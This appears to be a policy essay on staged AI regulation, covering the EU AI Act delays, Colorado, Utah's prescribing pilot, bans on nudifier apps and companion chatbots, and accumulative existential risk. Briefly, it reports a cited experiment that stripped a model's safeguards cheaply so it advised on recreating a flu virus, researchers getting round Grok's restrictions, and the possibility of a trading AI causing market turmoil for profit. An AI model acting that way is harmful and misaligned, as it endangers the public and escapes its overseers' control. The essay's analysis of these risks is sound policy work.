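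The Act came into force in August 2024, and its parts start to apply on different dates. *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), by the German workplace safety body KAN, describes the original timetable, which the Omnibus changed in 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight bans | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, and most penalties | Unchanged |
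| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties | Unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

Bans can start quickly because they only require people to stop doing something. A city that gives its residents a social score doesn't need a technical standard to stop. The Commission published guidelines on borderline cases, but most companies could tell whether a ban affected them without this guidance. But the bans were weak at first because the penalties started six months later.

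The high-risk rules need much more preparation. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but a vendor can't tell from the law whether a hiring program that wrongly rejects 3 per cent of applicants is accurate enough. Technical standards were supposed to supply this detail, and each country had to set up authorities to supervise vendors. Both were late. The European Union gives this as its reason for postponing the rules, and adds that starting on time could have raised companies' costs significantly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, presents the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

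The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether the standards and other support were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to A&amp;O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A fixed date is easier to plan for, and nobody can prolong the delay by working slowly on a standard. But if the standards aren't ready by December 2027, lawmakers will again have to choose between starting without them and postponing.

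So far, the stages of the EU's AI Act have depended on the calendar rather than on evidence about how each use performs. The European Commission has defended the gradual start as a chance to learn from the first rules before applying the rest, but regulators can't learn much about high-risk systems from the bans. When a company stops scoring people's social behaviour, for example, regulators don't learn how to measure the accuracy of a hiring program.

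### Old programs may never have to comply

The high-risk rules will apply to a program already on the market only if the vendor significantly changes its design after the rules start. Under the Omnibus, a program counts as already on the market once the vendor has sold one copy. A vendor that lawfully sells a single copy of its hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design for years without meeting the new requirements.

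Vendors and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems' design doesn't change. A hiring program made for town councils would have to meet the requirements by then, while a similar one made for shops might never have to.

Exempting existing products is common in product law, because it spares companies from redesigning everything at once. But the exemption could discourage improvements. If a vendor found that its hiring program unfairly penalized applicants for employment gaps, a thorough repair might count as a significant change and subject the vendor to all the duties it had avoided. The risk is smaller for software that vendors have to update often to keep their customers. Lawmakers could remove this risk by stating that a repair made only to reduce bias or errors doesn't end the exemption.

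### Why the Act bans social scoring but not automatic nuclear launch

The nine banned practices include social scoring, harmful manipulation, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, and some predictions that a person will commit a crime. The European Union calls them "particularly harmful and abusive" and says they conflict with its values and violate fundamental rights. None of them is likely to kill millions of people, but most, like mass surveillance, do harm even when they work as intended.

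AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons is the strongest candidate for a ban on grounds of survival, but the Act doesn't cover it. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the wording quoted on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, which reproduces the official explanation, calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI, but no treaty yet covers this use. Verfassungsblog notes that the limits of the exemption are also uncertain, because national security is hard to separate from public security. If an intelligence service and a police force used the same surveillance program, only the police would have to follow the Act.

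Research and development before a product reaches the market is exempt too, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. An EU ban on self-replicating AI wouldn't cover laboratory experiments unless lawmakers also narrowed this exemption.

The Act deals with catastrophic risks mainly through its duties for developers of general-purpose models. An EU code of practice from 2025 names four risks for developers to assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers who sign the code set their own level of acceptable risk and explain their reasons. The code is voluntary, and the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The Act's duty to assess and reduce serious risks is still binding.

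This arrangement partly reflects the EU's legal powers. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) aims to improve the internal market while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and member states keep control of their own defence. Timing may also have mattered, since the Commission proposed the law and its first four bans in 2021, before chatbots became widespread. But lawmakers added four more bans during the negotiations that followed, and when they reopened the list in the 2026 Omnibus, they added sexual images and child abuse material but nothing about loss of control. The Omnibus was meant to simplify the law, so it was unlikely to include a ban on existential grounds.

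Still, both lists suggest that European legislators are willing to ban a use when they can identify the victim and the right at stake, and when honest businesses would lose little. They seem to prefer to impose duties when the harm is uncertain and the same technology has many good uses. A ban based on the scale of a possible disaster would therefore require them to accept a reason they haven't yet used.

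### How the high-risk list can grow

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list without a full new law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, which reproduces the provision, sets two conditions. The use must belong to one of the areas already on the list, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already there. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider, among other things:

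- how widely people use the system or are likely to
- how independently it acts, and whether a person can override it
- what harm it has already caused, or what serious concerns people have raised
- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect
- whether the people affected can opt out, and how vulnerable they are
- how easily somebody could correct or reverse the result
- how large and how likely the benefits are

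The Commission could probably add programs that screen tenants, because access to essential services is already a listed area. Adding chatbots that act as friends to lonely teenagers would take a new law, however much harm they did, unless their use fell within a listed area.

These criteria resemble the questions a legislator should ask before an immediate ban, except that they don't directly address how fast the harm would unfold. But the Act defines reversibility very narrowly. A result that harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". Unlawful discrimination against an applicant therefore counts as hard to reverse, as a death does, even though the applicant can sue and may receive compensation. This stops vendors from arguing that every mistake can be fixed later. It also means the criterion can't separate everyday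 harms from catastrophic ones, because nearly every serious harm counts as hard to reverse.

Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block an addition within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. It can't add a ban this way, so Parliament and the Council must both pass a law for every new ban.

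Article 7 is in the postponed part of the Act and starts to apply to the listed uses in December 2027. The EU has therefore delayed both the rules and its main method of adjusting the list.

### Too much regulation, or too little protection?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU postponed the problem instead of solving it. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The Omnibus did remove some burdens by moving most rules for AI in machinery into the separate machinery law, giving smaller companies simpler forms, and softening the duty to train staff. But a vendor of hiring programs still faces essentially the same requirements, only later. If those requirements are excessive, Raposo is right that waiting won't improve them.

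The opposite criticism is that the delay leaves people unprotected. The hiring program in an earlier example wrongly rejected about 300 people a year, or about 400 over the sixteen months of the delay. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but applicants who don't know that a program was involved are unlikely to use their rights under those laws. The EU also postponed the duty to inform applicants.

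The EU could have answered much of both criticisms by staggering the high-risk duties. Companies can tell applicants about the program and keep logs without detailed technical standards, so those duties could have started in August 2026. The EU could have postponed only the requirements that companies couldn't meet without the standards, such as those on accuracy. Regulators would then have spent the sixteen months collecting evidence about errors and costs, some of which might have shown which requirements Raposo is right to call excessive.

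### Colorado replaced its law before it started

In 2024 Colorado passed what its supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. It covered systems that play a substantial part in consequential decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies would have had to guard against discrimination, manage risks and assess their systems' effects.

Colorado's AI Act was due to start in February 2026. Legislators moved the date to 30 June and then repealed the law in May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the replacement requires notices and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. It drops the original law's impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to growing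 concern about overregulation, and cites the EU's own delay as a sign of that concern. One government's postponement can make it easier for others to delay or weaken their own rules.

Under the new law, an employer must tell applicants if it uses a program that materially influences its decisions, and must explain the program's part in any rejection. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), applicants can ask how to correct false data but can't correct scores or predictions. An applicant marked down for an employment gap that never existed could therefore have the record corrected, but one with a real gap couldn't use this right to change the score, even if gaps predict performance poorly.

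California's rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's, but apply only if a program decides without real human involvement. Colorado's law also covers programs that merely assist. For human involvement to count in California, the reviewer must understand the program's output, examine it along with other information and have the authority to change the decision. A California business doesn't have to let applicants opt out of a hiring program that only assesses their ability to do the job and works without unlawful discrimination. This exception suits staged regulation because it gives vendors a reason to test whether their programs qualify.

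The enforcement and start date of Colorado's law could still change. The state's attorney general published draft rules in October and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says such a promise isn't binding. The Chamber wants at least twelve more months, a grace period or staged dates. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules instead. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might also delay the start.

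Colorado has spent more than two years revising its AI rules without any experience of enforcing them. Legislators had to rely on forecasts from companies, which have reason to exaggerate the costs, and from campaigners, who have reason to exaggerate the benefits. Even a short trial with large employers would have given them better information.

### Utah loosens oversight patient by patient

Utah is running a trial in which experience does determine the rules. On 5 October 2026, a state-approved pilot began that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of creams and other treatments for the skin. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes three stages:

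1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it.
3. From then on, a physician checks a sample every week.

Unlike the EU, Utah has supervised the use from the start, so it collects evidence from the first patient. Early on, a physician can stop a bad prescription, which limits the harm. Later mistakes may reach patients, but an unsuitable skin cream rarely does lasting damage.

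The more common the errors are, the more likely the trial is to reveal them. The chance of seeing at least one serious error among many patients follows the same formula as a gambler's chance of ruin over many bets.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of seeing one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

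The first stage would almost certainly expose a system that often makes serious errors, but it would probably miss an error that affects one patient in a thousand. Missing such an error may be acceptable for acne but not for a drug that could kill someone at the wrong dose. Physicians would need to review about 3,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error this rare. These estimates assume that physicians recognise every error.

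The number of patients is also a poor reason by itself to relax supervision. If physicians had to correct 20 of the first 100 prescriptions, the company shouldn't move to the second stage just because it has reached its 101st patient. Permission to advance should depend on the error rate, and full review should resume if later samples show a higher rate.

Europe plans something similar on a larger scale. By 2 August 2027, every EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where companies can test AI under an authority's supervision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A vendor could use one to try its hiring program on real applications while human recruiters made the decisions. Such close supervision takes a lot of staff time, so regulators couldn't give it to every hiring program or chatbot. They could reserve it for new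 uses in which a mistake would be serious but reversible, and apply what they learned to the general rules.

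## When should a regulated use become a prohibited one?

If the acne system in Utah began to make more mistakes, physicians could go back to approving every prescription. But a regulator also has to know when to stop a use altogether. It could set a date on which the use ends whatever the evidence shows, or ban the use only if it fails stated tests.

### A date set in advance

The best argument for a fixed end date is that users grow more dependent on an AI system over time. An employer that buys a hiring program may keep its experienced recruiters for a year or two, then stop replacing those who leave. After ten years, perhaps nobody at the company knows how to judge applications. A ban that would have been a nuisance in the first year would then halt hiring. If a legislature announces the end date at the start, the employer has a reason to keep its recruiters and investors have a reason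 to fund alternatives.

The objection to prohibiting regulated uses on a fixed date is that it would ban good uses along with bad ones. If a program that reads breast scans had missed fewer cancers than radiologists for ten years, some patients would die because it was banned on schedule.

Supporters of a fixed date for a ban could exempt uses that have proved safe or that people can't yet replace. The Montreal Protocol made a similar exemption for asthma inhalers, which kept using banned propellants until manufacturers had developed others. But a fixed date with exemptions for proven uses is a conditional ban that puts the burden of proof on the developer. It differs from a ban that requires evidence of harm only when the evidence is missing, in which case the use ends under the fixed date but continues under the other policy.

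Someone who agrees with Robert Hanna that dependence is itself the harm would reject accuracy as grounds for an exemption. But a regulator can measure dependence, for instance by testing each year how well radiologists read scans without the AI program.

Fixed dates are also less firm than they look. In 2023 the EU required new cars to emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. In December 2025, after carmakers complained, the Commission proposed relaxing the target. Any legislature can likewise relax a scheduled ban on an AI use, and probably will if no substitute is ready.

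### The parts of a conditional ban

A rule that bans a use only if it fails needs five parts. The figures below are illustrative.

| Part | What the law must settle | Example for a hiring program |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What to count, and who counts it | An outside auditor rechecks 1,000 rejected applicants a year and counts those who deserved an interview |
| Trigger | Which result leads to a ban | More than 5 per cent in two audits in a row |
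| Deadline | When the evidence is due | First audit within a year of the first sale |
| Decision-maker | Who declares that the program has failed | A regulator with no stake in selling or using it |
| Appeal | Who can overturn the decision, and what happens meanwhile | A court, with new sales on hold until it rules |

Requiring two failed audits before a ban makes it less likely that a good program will be banned by chance. If 4 per cent of the people a program rejects deserved an interview, a sample of 1,000 will show more than 5 per cent about one time in 20. Two samples in a row will do so only about one time in 400. A program with a true rate of 7 per cent would fail both audits about 98 per cent of the time. But the second audit takes another year, and if that program rejects 10,000 people a year, it will wrongly reject another 700. One failed audit should be enough for a ban where a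 mistake could kill someone.

The deadline matters because a vendor that expects to fail will be in no hurry to produce evidence. *The AI Red Line Challenge*, the article in Tech Policy Press, describes how guidance from the Biden White House dealt with this. It told federal agencies to stop using AI systems that affected people's safety or rights if the systems didn't meet minimum practices, so an agency that did nothing would lose its system. The article also argues that an assessment of an AI system has no real consequence unless it can end in a decision not to go ahead, as an environmental assessment can.

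### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that affects every scheme for regulating in stages. A government can easily redirect a new technology but doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

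Despite the dilemma, waiting can sometimes make sense. Governments that wait give up some control in exchange for information, so they should wait only if somebody is collecting it, as in Utah's pilot. By contrast, the EU's delay to its high-risk rules mainly gives companies sixteen more months to build hiring software into their work.

Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can still correct later. For AI, that depends mainly on whether the provider can withdraw the product. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model then gave advice on recreating a deadly flu virus. When anyone can download such a model, a regulator that waits for clear evidence of harm may be unable to act on it. Arbel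 and colleagues therefore want oversight to begin during research and development. They accept that nobody can yet be certain of the harms or benefits, so early oversight will sometimes restrict things that would have been harmless.

The dilemma is milder for a feature that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can switch it off in a day and the harm may show up just as quickly.

### Europe's ban on "nudifier" apps

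A nudifier app uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image of them. An early example, DeepNude, appeared in 2019. Its maker withdrew it within days, but others copied the idea.

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Within days, people were using it to undress real women and girls, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had posted 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total at just over three million, including images of men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the higher figure doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures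 of invented ones. On 9 January xAI limited image editing to paying customers, and five days later it restricted the undressing of real people. Researchers at the non-profit AI Forensics still found ways round the restrictions.

On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to ban apps that generate sexual deepfakes under the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, was not convinced at first, as she thought existing laws already went some way to ensuring compliance, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. But in March the Commission confirmed that the Act did not ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, according to The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026). France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened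 to block the Omnibus unless it included a ban. Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexual activity, without that person's explicit consent. The text lists the two separately, so some guides count ten bans in the Act rather than nine. The rules differ for sellers and users.

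- A provider may not sell a system meant to produce such material.
- A provider may not sell any other system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical changes, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards.
- A user may not use any system for the purpose of making such material, even if the system itself is legal.

The ban doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, images made with consent, or accidents. It doesn't stop developers from building systems technically able to generate such images, and it lets authorities and safety testers produce illegal material where national law allows. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

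An app built only to undress people is illegal whatever its maker does. A provider may sell a general image generator such as Grok as long as its safeguards keep up with the state of the art. The provider must also correct reported misuse. Disputes will mainly be about whether these measures are adequate. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban started and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so companies have to comply before they know its final interpretation.

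### Regulation followed by a ban, or a gap filled late?

Virkkunen now presents the ban as a response to the failure of lighter measures. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, she says removing images after the harm, or being open about them, is "not nearly enough". The EU already had rules on illegal content, and the Commission opened an investigation into X under them.

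But the EU had never set a test for nudifier apps, measured the harm they did or given their makers a deadline. The Act's first eight bans didn't cover these apps, so the new ban mostly filled a gap. It took effect less than a year after Grok's update, but seven years after DeepNude was released.

The yearly review of the banned list should have found the gap. The Commission missed its first deadline in August 2025 and sent its findings to lawmakers only in May 2026, when they were already working on the ban. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets two conditions for considering a new ban. A new practice must undermine EU values or rights in a way the current list doesn't cover, and other EU laws must not address it either. When the Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most saw no need for changes. They had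 little experience with the bans, which were three months old and not yet enforceable.

One government suggested a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission replied that other laws seemed to cover the risk, and promised to monitor it. Virkkunen first gave much the same answer about sexual deepfakes.

The timing was also lucky, because the Omnibus was already under negotiation when the scandal broke. Comments collected by the Council of the European Union (2026) show that Belgium supported the ban but didn't want it to delay the rest of the package. Without a suitable bill already in progress, lawmakers would have needed a new one, which commonly takes a year or more to pass in the EU.

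### Companion chatbots for minors

Companion chatbots play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Children's use of them is now the clearest test case for when to move from rules to a ban.

In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, alleging that the platform gave their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. According to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), the company agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. By then it had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters and let them create only stories and videos.

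Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs and possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy. In their notice, described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they said the platform had more than 20 million monthly users and accused the company of marketing it as harmless while knowing the risks. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI says the service will continue, without the accounts and data of users under 18.

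Character.AI's bankruptcy weakens one argument for regulating everyday uses in stages, which is that courts can compensate victims. The company had between $50 million and $100 million in assets when it filed. Families who sue a bankrupt company have to share what is left with its other creditors, and some may get very little. Before allowing a risky product for children, a regulator could require the provider to carry insurance.

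Lawmakers have so far mostly regulated companion chatbots rather than banned them. Since November 2025, New York has required the chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement. It also requires operators to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, and it allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

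California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in October 2025. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. Later that month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which proposed such a ban nationwide, with age checks for every user.

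### What evidence would justify the ban?

The lawsuits show that the danger is plausible, but a settlement doesn't establish that a chatbot caused a death. Counting deaths among users wouldn't establish it either. Suppose a million teenagers use an app, and 6 in 100,000 people their age die by suicide each year, roughly the American rate. About 60 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the app had no effect. If the app raised the risk by a fifth, about 72 would die, a difference that chance could easily produce.

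Regulators can learn more from tests of the product. An investigator could pose as a 14-year-old and raise the subject of suicide in 1,000 separate conversations. If the chatbot never gave a dangerous reply, the true rate of such replies would very probably be below 3 in 1,000. But an app that has 100,000 such conversations with young people each year could still give up to 300 dangerous replies. A regulator would need many more tests to call the app safe, though a handful of dangerous replies would be enough to call it unsafe.

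A developer might fix dangerous replies, but dependence is harder to fix because it comes from the qualities that make an AI companion attractive. To measure dependence, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use a companion less for some months, then compare their loneliness, sleep and friendships with those of a group that carried on as before. They could also make a rougher comparison between users just under 18, whom Character.AI restricts, and those just over.

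A ban for minors would be justified if well-run tests still found dangerous replies after developers had a fair chance to fix them, or if repeated trials found that ordinary use made young people worse off. In either case, regulators should first check that a narrower rule wouldn't work, such as a daily time limit or a ban on romantic role-play. Because the users are children and the worst outcome is death, a legislature could reasonably suspend open-ended companion chats for minors while it gathers this evidence, as Character.AI did on its own initiative. Researchers could continue the trials under supervision.

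A ban would also have drawbacks. Some isolated teenagers may get comfort from a companion, and the age checks would require adults to prove their age. Teenagers could also ask a general-purpose chatbot to act as a companion, so a ban that covered only products sold as companions might achieve little.

### Bans that came late

Governments have banned many products after years of ordinary use. These four examples show how long it can take.

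| Product | Early warning or first rules | Full ban | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn darts, United States | 1970: sales allowed only as a game for adults, with warnings | 1988 | 18 years |
| Powdered medical gloves, United States | 1998: campaigners petition for a ban | 2017 | 19 years |
| Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial countries | 1974: chemists warn that they could destroy ozone | 1996 | 22 years |
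| Leaded petrol for road vehicles, United States | 1924: refinery workers die of lead poisoning | 1996 | 72 years |

Lawn darts are the closest example of a conditional ban. The 1970 rules were meant to keep them away from children, but shops went on selling them beside toys. After a dart killed a seven-year-old girl in 1987, the regulator concluded that the rules had failed. The ozone treaty also became stricter in steps. In 1987 countries agreed only to halve their use of CFCs, but in 1990, after the evidence had grown stronger, they agreed to phase them out completely.

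Good substitutes made all these bans easier. Hospitals could already buy powder-free gloves, and most cars built from the mid-1970s ran on unleaded petrol because lead ruined their catalytic converters. Clear measurements also helped the bans on leaded petrol and CFCs. Americans' blood lead levels fell along with the amount of lead in petrol, and scientists could track CFCs in the atmosphere. Both industries also had few producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it came to support international limits when it expected to sell the replacements.

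Nudifier apps meet two of these conditions. They serve no legitimate need that other image tools can't, and a court can usually recognise a forbidden picture. But anyone with a downloadable model can make such an app, so there are many small producers. The Commission has therefore also questioned a few large companies that bring the apps to the public. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifiers off their services.

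Human recruiters are the obvious substitute for hiring programs, as long as employers still have some. Companion chatbots are the hardest of the three cases because their harm is difficult to measure and there is no easy way to give a lonely teenager a friend instead.

### How to force a decision

Legislatures often put off a ban because doing nothing is easier. The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires each state that joins to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Tech Policy Press fairly says the treaty "urges" countries to consider bans, because although the assessment is compulsory, each state judges for itself which uses are incompatible, and the clause sets no deadline. Even the EU's yearly review, which has a deadline, came nine months late without any consequence for the Commission.

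A sunset clause is stronger because the law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The clause can end a ban or a permission. If a state banned companion chatbots for minors for three years, developers would have to produce evidence of safety before the ban ran out. If it allowed the chatbots for three years instead, developers would still need that evidence before the permission lapsed, but children would use the chatbots in the meantime. Lawmakers should choose whichever default would do less damage if developers never produce the evidence.

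Renewing a permission can become routine. Section 702, an American surveillance power, has had an expiry date since 2008, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Agencies had come to rely on it, so letting it lapse looked riskier each time than keeping it. A permission for an everyday use of AI should therefore first expire within two or three years, while people can still manage without it. An independent report on its harms should appear several months before the renewal vote.

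## Can everyday uses add up to an existential risk?

With an expiry date and an independent report, a legislature can judge one use at a time. Programs that rank job applicants, approve loans, trade shares and keep lonely people company might each pass such a review. The most serious objection to sorting uses one by one is that they could still be dangerous in combination, and could cause a catastrophe even if everyone involved obeyed the rules.

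### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing the resources people need to live. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

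The mechanism has four stages. A fault in a bank's software could go through them as follows:

1. A disturbance starts in one place. The software wrongly blocks a large number of payments.
2. The disturbance spreads. Shops that were expecting the money can't pay their suppliers.
3. Feedback makes it larger. Suppliers demand cash in advance, so more shops run out of money.
4. The economy passes a threshold and changes abruptly. So many firms have closed that repairing the software doesn't bring them back.

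Savings, emergency loans and trust between businesses would normally stop this early. The accumulative theory is that years of smaller harms could leave too little of them to stop it.

Kasirzadeh sets a scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. By then, AI-generated fakes have made it hard to tell which news is true. Criminals control networks of hacked household devices, and people censor themselves because governments watch them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then the collapse begins:

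1. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.
2. The blackouts halt essential services and crash financial markets that were already unstable.
3. Protests and riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors in the unfamiliar conditions.
5. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

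Some of this lies outside everyday use. An attack on power grids is a crime, and a two-tier scheme would restrict the models best able to carry one out. But storms and faulty equipment also cause blackouts. The objection is about the fragility that turns a blackout into a collapse, and much of that fragility comes from uses a regulator would permit.

It is less clear that the collapse would be existential, since past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered within a few years. The scenario still lacks a reason why the survivors could never rebuild.

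### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to existential risk that requires no sudden shock. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work, money and cooperation. As AI replaces people, that dependence weakens, and institutions could gradually stop doing what people want even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

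| Area | Why it serves people now | What AI changes | Where this could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want | AI does the work, so less money reaches households | Most production serves AI operations, and people struggle to afford land and energy |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, so very destructive ones tend to die out | AI creates, selects and spreads ideas | Ideas that harm people keep spreading without them |
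| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate | AI supplies revenue, administration and policing | People still vote, but votes and protests change little |

The closest existing comparison is a state funded by oil revenue. It needs little tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might behave similarly, and it could also use AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order.

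Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three areas can do harm as well as keep each area in check. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend its profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. A remedy in one area can also weaken another. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, households could buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. The pressure to automate is much the same everywhere, because a firm, ministry or army that insists on human decisions may lose to a faster rival.

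Staged regulation could react too late to this process. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. A regulator that waited for wages to fall would see only rising wages until the collapse began.

This outcome fits the definition of an existential risk better than the 2040 scenario does, because the loss of control would be permanent. But it depends on AI replacing people in nearly all important work, including government. Wide use of AI as an assistant would not be enough.

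### Ten banks and one shared flaw

Permitted systems can also fail together in a simpler way. Suppose ten banks each use an AI program to decide which small businesses get loans. A supervisor approves any program with at most a 2 per cent chance a year of causing ruinous losses, and all ten qualify.

If the programs fail independently, five or more banks will suffer ruinous losses in the same year only about once every 1.3 million years. But suppose all ten vendors built their programs on the same model, which was trained on data from years of low interest rates. When rates rise, every program will underestimate how many borrowers will default.

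| Source of each bank's 2 per cent risk | Result of each bank's own test | Chance per year that at least five banks fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws | Pass | 1 in 1.3 million |
| One-tenth from a shared flaw | Pass | 1 in 500 |
| Entirely from a shared flaw | Pass | 1 in 50 |

The supervisor can't tell these cases apart by testing each program alone. Even a small shared flaw makes a joint failure thousands of times more likely.

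After such a failure, the banks would lend less, healthy businesses would be unable to borrow, and some of them would default too. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that this kind of failure can happen even where each firm manages its own risks well. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, many firms underestimated the same risks at the same time. Trading programs could make matters worse if they held similar investments and all sold at once. The Bank adds that an advanced program might learn that it profits from market turmoil and act to cause some.

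Millions of people lost their jobs or homes in the 2008 financial crisis, but countries recovered. A flaw shared by many lending programs is therefore a strong reason to regulate lenders as a group, but it would be an existential risk only as part of a much longer chain of failures.

### Evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes

Buying AI models from different vendors may not prevent them from failing together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

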